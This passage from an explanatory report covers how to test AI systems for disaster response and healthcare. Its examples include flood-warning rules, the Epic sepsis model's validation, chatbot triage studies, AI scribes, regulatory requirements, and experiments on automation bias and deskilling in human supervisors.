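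The experiments assume a capable attacker. Imgrund and colleagues had full knowledge of the model and changed its processed input on a computer, without tampering with a satellite. But many weather models are public, and the observations come from many countries. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that large-scale use should wait until the data sources can be fully trusted. Waiting would also delay the better storm tracks, so it is more practical for a warning service to keep an independent check, such as local gauges, radar and a forecaster who can overrule the model. In an exercise, the service can give forecasters one forecast that contradicts the other evidence and see whether they notice in time.

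### Supporting decisions during a disaster

During a disaster, AI may suggest when to issue a flood warning, map damaged buildings from the air, or summarize hundreds of messages for the incident commander. These tools usually work best with complete and recent information, which tends to be hard to get in a disaster. Tests should therefore deliberately give them incomplete and outdated information.

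| Disruption | What testers do | Pass criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged communications | Cut off half the river gauges and delay field reports by an hour | The screen marks areas without current data as unknown, never as safe |
| Conflicting reports | Have one crew report a bridge open and another report it closed 20 minutes later | The tool shows both reports with their times and suggests no route over the bridge until someone confirms it |
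| Outdated maps | Delete a new housing estate and restore a road that no longer exists | Once a crew corrects the map, every later suggestion uses the correction |
| Rumours | Send one false report of a dam failure from forty accounts | The tool treats the forty messages as unconfirmed copies and asks a person to check with the dam operator |

The last test also needs a version in which the dam really is failing, because the first messages may still come from frightened strangers, and a tool that learns to ignore them is dangerous. Testers should run both versions in random order and measure how long the team takes to contact the dam operator in each.

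A damage-mapping model compares images from before and after a disaster. Testers should keep whole disasters out of the training data, because images from one earthquake resemble each other and splitting them randomly between training and testing would overstate the model's accuracy. They should score collapsed buildings, flooded buildings and areas under cloud separately, since a house with a flooded ground floor can look intact from above. The main measure should be whether search teams reach the worst-hit streets sooner than they would with phone reports alone, so the test has to include someone who assigns the teams.

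To test a language-model assistant that summarises field messages, testers can write 300 messages that contain 20 critical facts, such as a care home without power. They then count how many of these facts the summary omits, how many it gets wrong, and how many claims it includes that were in none of the messages. The test needs many messages because an assistant that summarises 30 well may omit facts when given 300. One team should make decisions using the assistant while a second team works from the same messages without it. If the second team makes the same decisions just as quickly, the assistant adds a risk and no benefit.

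### Testing with few past disasters

The first step is to replay past events that the developers did not use to develop the software. The software should receive each piece of data when it became available in the real event, with the gaps and errors it had then. Archives often contain corrected river levels that nobody had during the flood. A language model's training data may also include accounts of a famous disaster, so testers should change the names and places or use a recent event. The replay must also include quiet periods and near misses. Chalumeau and colleagues tested only on real cyclones, and they acknowledge that this cannot show how often a model predicts a cyclone that never forms.

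Varying the events makes a small collection more useful. Testers can move a flood to a holiday weekend, raise the river by half a metre or disable the gauge that gave the first warning. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) made small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona (2022), which had moved north over the Atlantic. The altered storm took a track like that of Hurricane Sandy, which turned west and struck the US East Coast in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hPa lower than Sandy's. They produced similar extremes from four other hurricanes. A forecaster should check that such storms are physically plausible, and testers should avoid creating them with the model under test, because the storms would share that model's blind spots. Ten variations of one flood also provide much less evidence than ten different floods.

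In a tabletop exercise, the people who would manage a real disaster sit in a room, receive the replayed information in stages and say what they would do. The exercise costs little and shows whether they understand the software's output and who has the authority to act on it. The organisers can run the same event with two teams, one with the software and one without.

A field exercise then tests what people tend to assume in a tabletop exercise, such as that the siren works and the buses have drivers. Staff send real messages, clearly marked as an exercise, and move real vehicles, while observers time each step. The field exercise should include at least one failure that staff don't expect, within the stop rules for red-team exercises.

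Once the software is in use, reviewers need a record of its forecasts and suggestions exactly as staff saw them, and of what staff did and when. They should review false alarms and uneventful days as well as disasters. Otherwise they will find the floods that the software missed but few of the needless evacuations it caused. Testers can add each reviewed event to the replay collection, but they should withhold some events from the developers.

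### A flood-warning example

Suppose 2,000 people live on the flood plain of a river town. A warning takes 2 hours to reach them, after which 400 people an hour can leave. 1,800 people leave and 200 refuse, so a full evacuation takes 6.5 hours. The town tests a flood model by replaying 40 years of high water, including 10 floods. For each year's test, the supplier retrained the model without that year's data. The table compares four rules for acting on the model's flood probability. The last column averages over all 10 floods, including those without a warning.

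| Rule | Floods with an evacuation order | Needless evacuations | Average number of people still there when the water arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evacuate 24 hours ahead if the probability is at least 20% | 9 | 36 | 380 |
| Evacuate 24 hours ahead if it is at least 50% | 6 | 8 | 920 |
| Evacuate 4 hours ahead if it is at least 50% | 9 | 4 | 1,280 |
| Move 200 care-home residents 24 hours ahead at 20%, and everyone else 12 hours ahead at 40% | 8 | 10 | 540 |

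A test that does not score lead time would rank the 4-hour rule first, because it has the best ratio of hits to false alarms. A supplier could truthfully advertise it as 90% detection with one false alarm every ten years. But it would leave the most people in the water, because only 800 can get out in the 2 hours after the warning arrives.

The 20% rule leaves the fewest people behind if 90% of residents leave when told to, but four in five of its evacuations are needless. If residents lose patience and the share who leave falls below about 81%, the two-stage rule protects more people. That rule's early stage moves care-home residents in one flood for which the full order never comes, but it would also move them needlessly 36 times, which is risky for frail people. The town has to weigh this benefit against the risk with the care homes, because the model cannot calculate that trade-off.

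Ten floods are too few to choose between rules with similar results. A rule that detects 9 out of 10 could have a true detection rate anywhere from 55% to almost 100%. The town also picked its thresholds from the same floods it used to score them, which makes the rules look better than they are. The town should check the chosen rule on varied floods and comparable rivers before adopting it.

A field exercise could still change the choice. If damaged phone masts mean the warning takes 5 hours to reach residents instead of 2, the 12-hour stage leaves 7 hours for an evacuation that needs 4.5. A warning sent under the 4-hour rule would reach residents after the water did.

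## Testing AI in healthcare

Developers of medical AI have more past cases to test on than flood forecasters, who have few. A large hospital records thousands of patients a month and what happened to them, so developers can test a system in stages before doctors rely on it. The later stages usually cost more, but they reveal problems that the earlier ones cannot.

| Stage | What the team does | What it can reveal for the first time |
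|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Runs the model on past records from the hospital that supplied the training data | Whether the records contain enough information to predict the outcome |
| External validation | Runs the model on records from other hospitals or later years | Whether it depends on one hospital's patients, equipment or habits |
| Silent trial | Runs it on live data in shadow mode | Late or missing data, downtime, and how many alerts a shift would get |
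| Supervised pilot | Shows the output to a few clinicians, with someone checking every case | How staff understand it, use it or ignore it |
| Prospective comparison, ideally randomised | Compares patients treated with and without it | Whether patients do better |

Hospital records, like archives of corrected river levels, can give a model information that nobody had at the time. For example, a database may list a blood result under the time a nurse took the sample, even though the laboratory reported it an hour later. External validation at a second hospital may not reveal the mistake, because that hospital's database may record times the same way. In a silent trial, the model runs on live data, so it receives the result only after the laboratory reports it.

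Clinicians first react to the AI's output in a pilot. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) reports one such pilot in a primary care clinic. Pilots are usually too small to measure rare harm. If none of 100 patients is seriously injured, the true rate of serious injury could still be about 3%.

Randomising individual patients gives the clearest comparison, but a doctor who sees alerts for half of her patients may start to watch the other half more closely. A hospital can randomise whole wards or weeks instead, but it then needs more patients to allow for clustering.

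### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic Systems, an American supplier of hospital record software, released a model that recalculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, of which 2,552 involved sepsis.

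Researchers measured an AUC of 0.63 for Epic's sepsis model. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a random patient with sepsis a higher score than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The model raised alerts in 18% of stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases, and only about one alert in eight was correct. It identified only 183 patients with sepsis whom staff had not treated promptly, or one for every 38 stays with an alert.

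Part of the gap came from different definitions. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes. One of the researchers said in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition with little clinical meaning. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model could score well by flagging patients the doctor was already treating. Testers can check for this by counting only the alerts that come before the first order for antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test.

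*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* lists published AUCs for this sepsis model from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. A single external validation would therefore not have been enough to show how well the model performs.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can retrain on their own records. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems, all of which had retrained it. The new version issued alerts while the old one ran in the background without issuing any. The new version did better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92 against 0.65 to 0.84. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using the old version.

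The results also show why each hospital has to run its own check:

- To detect 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to raise an alert at a score of 14, and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would detect fewer than 60%.
- At Michigan, 13% of the visits with an alert involved sepsis. If testers instead count each 15-minute score, and ask whether sepsis followed within four hours, only 2% of the alerts were right. Both figures describe the same model at the same threshold.
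- Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis patients met the definition in that hour without one, and the study excluded them. Counting them as missed would reduce the detection rate from 60% to about 42%.

Staff may recognise many of the excluded patients on arrival, so the 42% figure could understate the model's usefulness, but a buyer still needs to know it. *Transforming sepsis management* likewise recommends considering detection rates and correct alerts at the threshold staff will use, not just the AUC.

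The 2026 study counted a case as sepsis only if staff took a culture and gave antibiotics. An alert can prompt both, so the model can influence which cases count as sepsis and may look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the switch between versions, which makes a large effect unlikely. Testing both versions silently, with the alerts hidden from staff, would have given a cleaner comparison, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts, which is a good reason to run silent trials before a model goes into use.

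The study also did not measure whether fewer patients died. The researchers cite a randomised trial of a sepsis warning system for emergency doctors and pharmacists, which measured how soon patients got antibiotics. A hospital would need a similar trial to know whether its own alerts help.

### Measuring harmful advice

Language models do well on medical exam questions, but the scoring doesn't reward avoiding harm. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Haredasht et al., 2025) presents a benchmark built from 100 cases in which a Stanford doctor had asked a specialist for advice. A panel of 29 physicians rated 4,249 possible actions, such as ordering a test or starting a drug. A model can therefore fail by recommending something harmful or by leaving out something the patient needs.

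The 2026 version of the study covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before they answer. Following their advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The clinical tools had the lowest error rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which are hard to catch because an answer that leaves out a vital test reads just as well as a complete one.

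These percentages are not injury rates, because the automatic grader counts an action as missing unless the answer states it, even though a doctor might take that step anyway. The cases also come from outpatient care, where problems are often puzzling but rarely urgent.

The benchmark's 1,100 tasks consist of 100 original cases and ten variants of each. Wu and colleagues report correlations of 0.5 to 0.85 between results on versions of the same case. By the design-effect formula, the 1,100 tasks therefore provide about as much evidence as 116 to 183 independent ones, and the researchers widened their confidence intervals to allow for this. The variants change details that should not affect the advice, and every model did worse on them. A hospital can vary its own cases in the same way, for example by adding an irrelevant old knee operation to the patient's history.

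Grading thousands of answers by hand is slow, so developers use other language models as judges. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) collected 35 scores for each of 2,849 answers. It cites research in which different models hardly agreed on absolute scores. In NOHARM, by contrast, the AI grader agreed with physicians about as closely as the physicians agreed with each other. This is probably because NOHARM's grader only had to match each answer to a list of actions that physicians had already rated, whereas a judge without a list has to decide what counts as harm. Hospitals that use AI judges should have clinicians write such a list first.

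A list can't include dangers that nobody foresaw, so clinicians also need to test the AI without one. *No-Harm-Jury* cites one physician-led evaluation in which 5% to 13% of chatbot answers to real patients' questions were unsafe. In a local exercise, clinicians can write questions that mention the danger only in passing. A woman might ask how much ibuprofen she can take for back pain and mention three sentences later that she is 32 weeks pregnant. Each failure the clinicians find can become a new case in the benchmark.

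Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised study of 101 doctors, who each wrote plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two using anything they liked. Access to AI improved the doctors' plans modestly, but the plans still scored below those of many AI systems working alone. Doctors who used the assistant exchanged fewer than two messages per case on average and often left out its good suggestions. If they had adopted every suggestion, their plans would have scored higher than both the ones they wrote and the assistant's own. Testing human supervision means checking whether people neglect good advice, as well as checking for automation bias.

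### Triage by consumer chatbots

Patients who ask a chatbot how urgent their symptoms are may have no doctor to check the answer. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for such users in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) tested it on 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether friends or relatives played down the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department.

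In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%), the chatbot recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. All 64 responses concerned either a severe asthma attack or ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The chatbot missed no emergencies in a further 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, so the 52% is a poor estimate of how often it misses emergencies in general.

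The results are good evidence that the chatbot is weak at judging cases where the danger lies in how the illness will develop. In one asthma response, it identified rising carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. Testers should therefore write cases that look mild now but will be life-threatening in a few hours.

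Another failure emerged in tests using matched pairs of messages, in which a patient reported thoughts of taking a lot of pills. A banner with a crisis helpline appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when it also contained normal blood results. Blood tests do not measure suicide risk, so the banner should have appeared every time.

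In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the 52% came from how the test was set up. The original prompt required a single-letter answer and did not allow questions. The researchers ran one version of each of the 60 cases through six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table gives the results for the four emergency cases.

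| Format | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, answer by letter | 17% |
| Patient's own style, answer in free text | 50% |
| Patient's own style, answer by letter | 21% |

All the free-text errors were advice to see a doctor the same day. The original scale has no such level, so the graders placed it under 24 to 48 hours. Many answers also told patients to go to hospital if another sign appeared, but there is no way to follow this up in a test with only one message. In a separate experiment with another asthma case, the format had the opposite effect. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of the 25 answers it gave by letter and in all 25 it gave in free text.

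Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health itself, so they have not shown that it is safe. In the data that Ramaswamy and colleagues released, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the same four versions. Testers should use the format a chatbot's users will see, let the chatbot ask its questions, and have clinicians decide beforehand whether "see a doctor today" passes. That advice probably should not pass for someone who is struggling to breathe.

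Newer models still miss some emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 understated the urgency in 4 of 50 responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. The true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could be anywhere from 2% to 19%, even if the 50 responses were independent. These figures do not show an improvement on the earlier 52%, because the cases were different.

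### Why a good model can fail with a real user

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested LLMs with ordinary people asking the questions in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. In 2024 they recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each up to two of ten invented medical situations. Participants had to decide what kind of care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had in mind. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or trusted websites such as the NHS's.

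The models named a relevant condition 95% of the time when the researchers gave them the full text of each situation. People using the same models did so in less than 35% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right kind of care 56% of the time, while their users did so at most 44% of the time, about the same as the control group.

In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, largely because people had not told them enough. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important details, and only 7 of those 16 users added more later. Users were also hardly better than chance at picking the correct conditions from the models' suggestions, which averaged 2.2 per conversation and were correct about a third of the time.

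Small differences in wording also changed the advice people received. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants did not predict these failures. For the same conditions, models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions while their users scored below 20%. Bean and colleagues also replaced the participants with patients simulated by a language model. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and their scores showed no relationship to those of real people. Simulation can still find faults, but good results with simulated patients are weak evidence of how a model will perform with real ones.

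The participants were not ill, and all three models are now old. A newer model may ask better questions, and a frightened person may give even worse answers. The tests of newer models described above don't show whether either is true, because they used written cases or doctors. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji says that real-world triage is the decisive test and that he thinks human clinicians still have the advantage there.

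A hospital that wants to offer a chatbot to patients can repeat the experiment on a small scale. For each conversation, reviewers should record whether the user gave the crucial fact, whether the chatbot then gave the right advice, and whether the user chose the right care. Suppose 200 people try a case that needs an ambulance. The crucial symptom is mentioned by 120 of them, the chatbot tells 114 of those to call an ambulance, and 80 of the 114, and nobody else, say they would. The chatbot was right in 95% of the conversations where it was told the symptom, but only 40% of all users would have called. Better medical knowledge could help at most the 6 people who mentioned the symptom and got the wrong advice. Asking about the symptom could help up to 80 people who didn't mention it, and clearer advice could help up to 34 who were told to call but wouldn't have.

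### AI note-taking

An AI scribe is software that listens to a consultation and drafts the record for the doctor to sign. Testers check the draft for facts that the software left out, made up or changed, as they do with other summaries by language models. The software might write "lungs clear" when nobody listened to the chest, turn 15 mg into 50 mg, or record the mother's cancer as the patient's.

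A reviewer who reads only the AI-written note can't see what is missing. To find omissions, two clinicians should first listen to the recording and list the facts that matter for treatment, then look for each one in the note. They should also trace every statement in the note back to the recording to find any that were invented. If the product normally deletes recordings, the hospital has to arrange in advance to keep them, with patients' consent.

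Some consultations deserve extra attention, including those with interpreters, several people talking at once, or a doctor who examines the patient in silence. Suppose interpreters take part in 10% of consultations. A random sample of 300 notes would include about 30 from interpreted consultations, and finding no serious errors in those 30 would still be compatible with an error rate of up to 9.5%. It is better to draw 200 notes from interpreted consultations and 200 from ordinary ones. If reviewers find serious errors in 2 of the ordinary notes and 12 of the interpreted ones, the rates are 1% and 6%. The overall rate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 6% = 1.5%. Pooling the samples without this weighting would wrongly give 3.5%.

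Reviewers should check both the draft and the signed note to see which errors doctors correct. For a baseline, the hospital should record some consultations where the scribe isn't used, and have reviewers score both sets of notes in the same way without telling them which are which. Testers should also trace a few errors through later records, because a wrong allergy in one note can reappear in referral letters and prescriptions for years.

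### What regulators and health systems require

In the United States, makers of most higher-risk medical devices need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them, and again before making changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorise specified changes in advance. The plan describes the changes and how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. Congress created this option in 2022, and the FDA finalised its guidance for AI in December 2024.

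A plan for a sepsis alarm might allow retraining on a hospital's own records, provided that the new version still detects at least 60% of cases in patients whose records were not used in the retraining. If it detects only 55%, the maker cannot release it under the plan. Extending the alarm from adults to children would probably need a new application.

Some software that advises health professionals is exempt from US medical device regulation, as long as it does not analyse medical images or signals and the professional can independently review the reasons for its advice. The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. Buyers should ask whether the supplier claims the exemption, because the FDA may never have seen an exempt tool's test results.

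England's health service has two clinical safety standards that apply alongside device law. DCB0129 covers the manufacturer of health software, and DCB0160 covers the organisation that installs it. Both the manufacturer and the organisation must appoint a registered clinician as clinical safety officer and keep a hazard log and a safety case. DCB0160 matters because the manufacturer cannot know that a hospital has slow wifi or a night shift with one nurse. NHS England has been reviewing both standards, so anyone applying them may need to check which version is in force.

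The standards rank hazards by severity and likelihood. Leveson and Thomas object that nobody can know the likelihood of a software failure in advance, and their objection applies here too. A safety officer can partly answer it by recording which test supports each likelihood estimate and marking the estimates that rest on opinion.

The AI Airlock is a programme in which the UK's medical device regulator, the MHRA, works with selected companies on problems its rules do not yet handle well. It began in 2024, and its second phase included AI note-taking tools, also called scribes. Taking part does not count as approval. NHS England's 2025 guidance on scribes distinguishes software that only transcribes from software that also summarises with generative AI, which is likely to be a medical device, so a buyer should ask about the summary function separately.

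In the EU, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment is at least a class IIa device, so an outside organisation called a notified body must assess it. The class rises with the harm that a wrong decision could cause, up to class III for death or irreversible damage. The maker must show that the output is clinically meaningful, that the software calculates it correctly, and that the software works in the intended patients. Makers can often use past records as evidence, so a CE mark does not mean that anyone has run a randomised trial. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the classification rule for software, a change that may since have become law.

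The EU AI Act has a provision similar to the American change plan. A provider can change a learning system without a new assessment if it described the change in the first assessment.

Medical device law in the US and Europe mostly does not cover general-purpose chatbots, because coverage depends on the maker's stated purpose. OpenAI described ChatGPT Health as helping to recommend how urgently to see a clinician, but such products typically carry a disclaimer that they are not for diagnosis or treatment. Ramaswamy and colleagues object that these products act as triage tools despite the disclaimer, and suggest safety checks before release like those for medical devices. At launch, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in the EU, Switzerland or the UK, according to *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds*.

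A hospital that sets up a general model for a medical task can become the provider under the EU AI Act, as in the earlier example of a chatbot that ranks emergency patients, and may also become the maker of a medical device. An English hospital would also need a DCB0160 safety case, which would be hard to write if the model's developer had produced no hazard log under DCB0129. A doctor who pastes a patient's history into a public chatbot bypasses all these checks, so hospitals should find out how often that happens and offer a tested alternative.

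## Testing human supervision

Suppliers often defend an AI system's error rate by pointing out that a person checks its output. Even where the EU AI Act requires human oversight, assigning a supervisor does not show that they would notice a mistake, so that needs its own test.

Suppose the call software misses 5% of emergencies, or 50 of the region's 1,000 life-threatening calls a week. If call-takers catch 90% of those misses, 5 remain, or 0.5% of emergencies. If they come to rely on the software and catch only 40%, 30 remain, or 3%. A test of the software alone would give the same result in both cases, although six times as many patients are at risk in the second.

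Supervisors can also reject correct advice. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a paper by five radiology societies, calls this algorithmic aversion. If the software misses a share m of emergencies, call-takers catch a share c of those misses, and they wrongly downgrade a share w of the emergencies it rated correctly, the combined miss rate is m(1 − c) + (1 − m)w. With m at 5%, c at 40% and w at 2%, this is 3% + 1.9% = 4.9%, which is worse than the 4% that call-takers miss without software. Dispatchers in the Copenhagen trial missed about 7% of cardiac arrests despite a correct alert, so w can be well above zero.

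### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast images. The radiologists believed an AI system had suggested a category for each mammogram. The suggestions were right for the first 10, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

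| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms. The review *Augmentation or erosion* cautions against applying these figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated. The suggestions were also wrong 30% of the time, which gave the radiologists more reason for suspicion than a tool that rarely errs would. The comparison is between good and bad advice, so it doesn't show how much worse bad advice is than no advice.

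In a later experiment with a commercial AI tool, 10 readers interpreted 60 cases without AI, then read them again with it six weeks later, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. By the arithmetic above, if the AI missed 5% of cancers, 1.5% of all cancers would still go undetected at the 71% rate and 3.1% at the 39% rate.

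The readers coped better with false alarms. Of the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, they correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. Eye tracking showed they fixated slightly less often on the cancers the AI had missed, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. The experiment was small, and two-thirds of its cases were cancers, far more than in real screening. Still, it suggests that testers should worry most about cases where the software flags nothing.

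But false alarms can mislead inexperienced staff. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers each assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%. Each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings.

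The review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes similar effects in chest X-rays and pathology. With chest X-rays, clinicians followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable, so a warning in the training manual is probably not enough. The review found no comparable experiment in ultrasound. These experiments all used images, and a call-taker, who can question the caller, may do better or worse.

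### Loss of skill

Automation bias affects decisions made while the AI is running, whereas the loss of skill that CISA and ASD's ACSC warn about would show up when the AI fails. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this loss of skill among 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it only on some days.

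Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). When they used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, not significantly different from their earlier unaided rate. The researchers therefore suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group had become worse at working without it. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that this is hard to support without checking whether those doctors had used AI before.

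The main objection is that other things changed at the same time, including the total number of examinations, which rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, says that a heavier workload could have lowered the detection rate. Budzyń and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to the suspension of Poland's screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from the waiting list. Those patients may have differed from earlier ones in ways that the researchers' adjustments for age and sex did not capture. Zhou adds that the study has no data on how long doctors spent looking as they withdrew the instrument, which could strongly affect what they found.

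Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. A habit of waiting for the AI's marks would be easier to reverse, but it would cause the same misses during an outage.

A prospective trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before the AI period and 27.2% after it. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment, this final rate was not significantly different from the initial one.

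The trial does not refute the Polish study, as Pedersen and colleagues acknowledge. They tested doctors after the AI had been removed, while Budzyń and colleagues tested doctors who were still using it on other days. Any loss of skill might fade once people work unaided again. An emergency service is more like the Polish centres, because its software will fail on a day when staff expect to use it. The Norwegian results for experienced doctors are also roughly compatible with a fall to 23%. The inexperienced doctors had more practice by the end, which could hide a loss.

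In their reply to letters about the Polish study, Budzyń and colleagues call the study hypothesis-generating, which is a fair description. A service can test the hypothesis on its own staff at little cost.

### When the supervisor gives the wrong answer

In January 2026, an empty driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the case in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

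Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the bus, four of them before the assistant answered. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, so it is too early to blame the assistant's attention, the video or the way the question appeared on the screen.

A month before the incident, Waymo had told NHTSA of a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars. Waymo told CBS News that its cars safely handle thousands of school bus encounters a week and that it was confident they did so better than human drivers (*NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*). In November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles (*US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, Claims Journal, 2026). The query concerns whether the 2025 recall worked (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*).

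In the January case, a car that was better at recognizing school buses would still have driven past if it accepted the assistant's wrong answer, so an operator has to test the assistants too. It can show them recorded scenes with known answers, including partly hidden or half-extended stop arms, in the same format and at the same pace as live questions. If assistants get 1,000 questions a week about buses with active signals and wrongly answer "No" to 1 in 200, five cars a week will drive past. To rule out that error rate with 95% confidence, assistants would have to answer 598 recorded scenes of such buses without a wrong "No".

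The operator can also limit the harm that a remote assistant's wrong answer can do. For example, the car could stay stopped until its own cameras see the school bus's stop arms fold, or until a second assistant independently agrees. Testers would then check how often the car blocks traffic unnecessarily. Tests of the whole service would check whether remote staff can cope when many cars need help at once.

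### Testing with seeded errors

In a seeded-error test, staff work with software output that contains mistakes known only to the testers, who measure how the staff respond. The mistakes should come from failures found in earlier tests, because invented ones may be too obvious. The call centre would run the test on its replica, with actors as callers. A hospital can mix old scans with known diagnoses into a training worklist that cannot send reports to patients' records.

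Suppose 20 call-takers each handle 200 test calls over several shifts. In each call-taker's set, the software rates 10 emergencies as "routine", which gives 200 seeded misses in total. It rates another 20 emergencies correctly and gives a false red warning for 10 minor problems. The other 160 calls are ordinary. If results from the same call-taker are somewhat alike (ρ = 0.1), the design effect is 1.9, and the test measures the catch rate to within about 10 percentage points.

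Seeded misses make up 1 in 20 of these calls, whereas in the region's live service only 1 call in 400 is an emergency that the software misses. Staff who keep finding errors are likely to become more alert, so the test may overstate how well they catch misses in live service. Testers can check this by giving some call-takers a set with 1 seeded miss in 100 and seeing whether they catch a smaller share. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied the same problem with mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The images came with the original radiologists' assessments, so behaviour in the test can be compared with behaviour in routine work.

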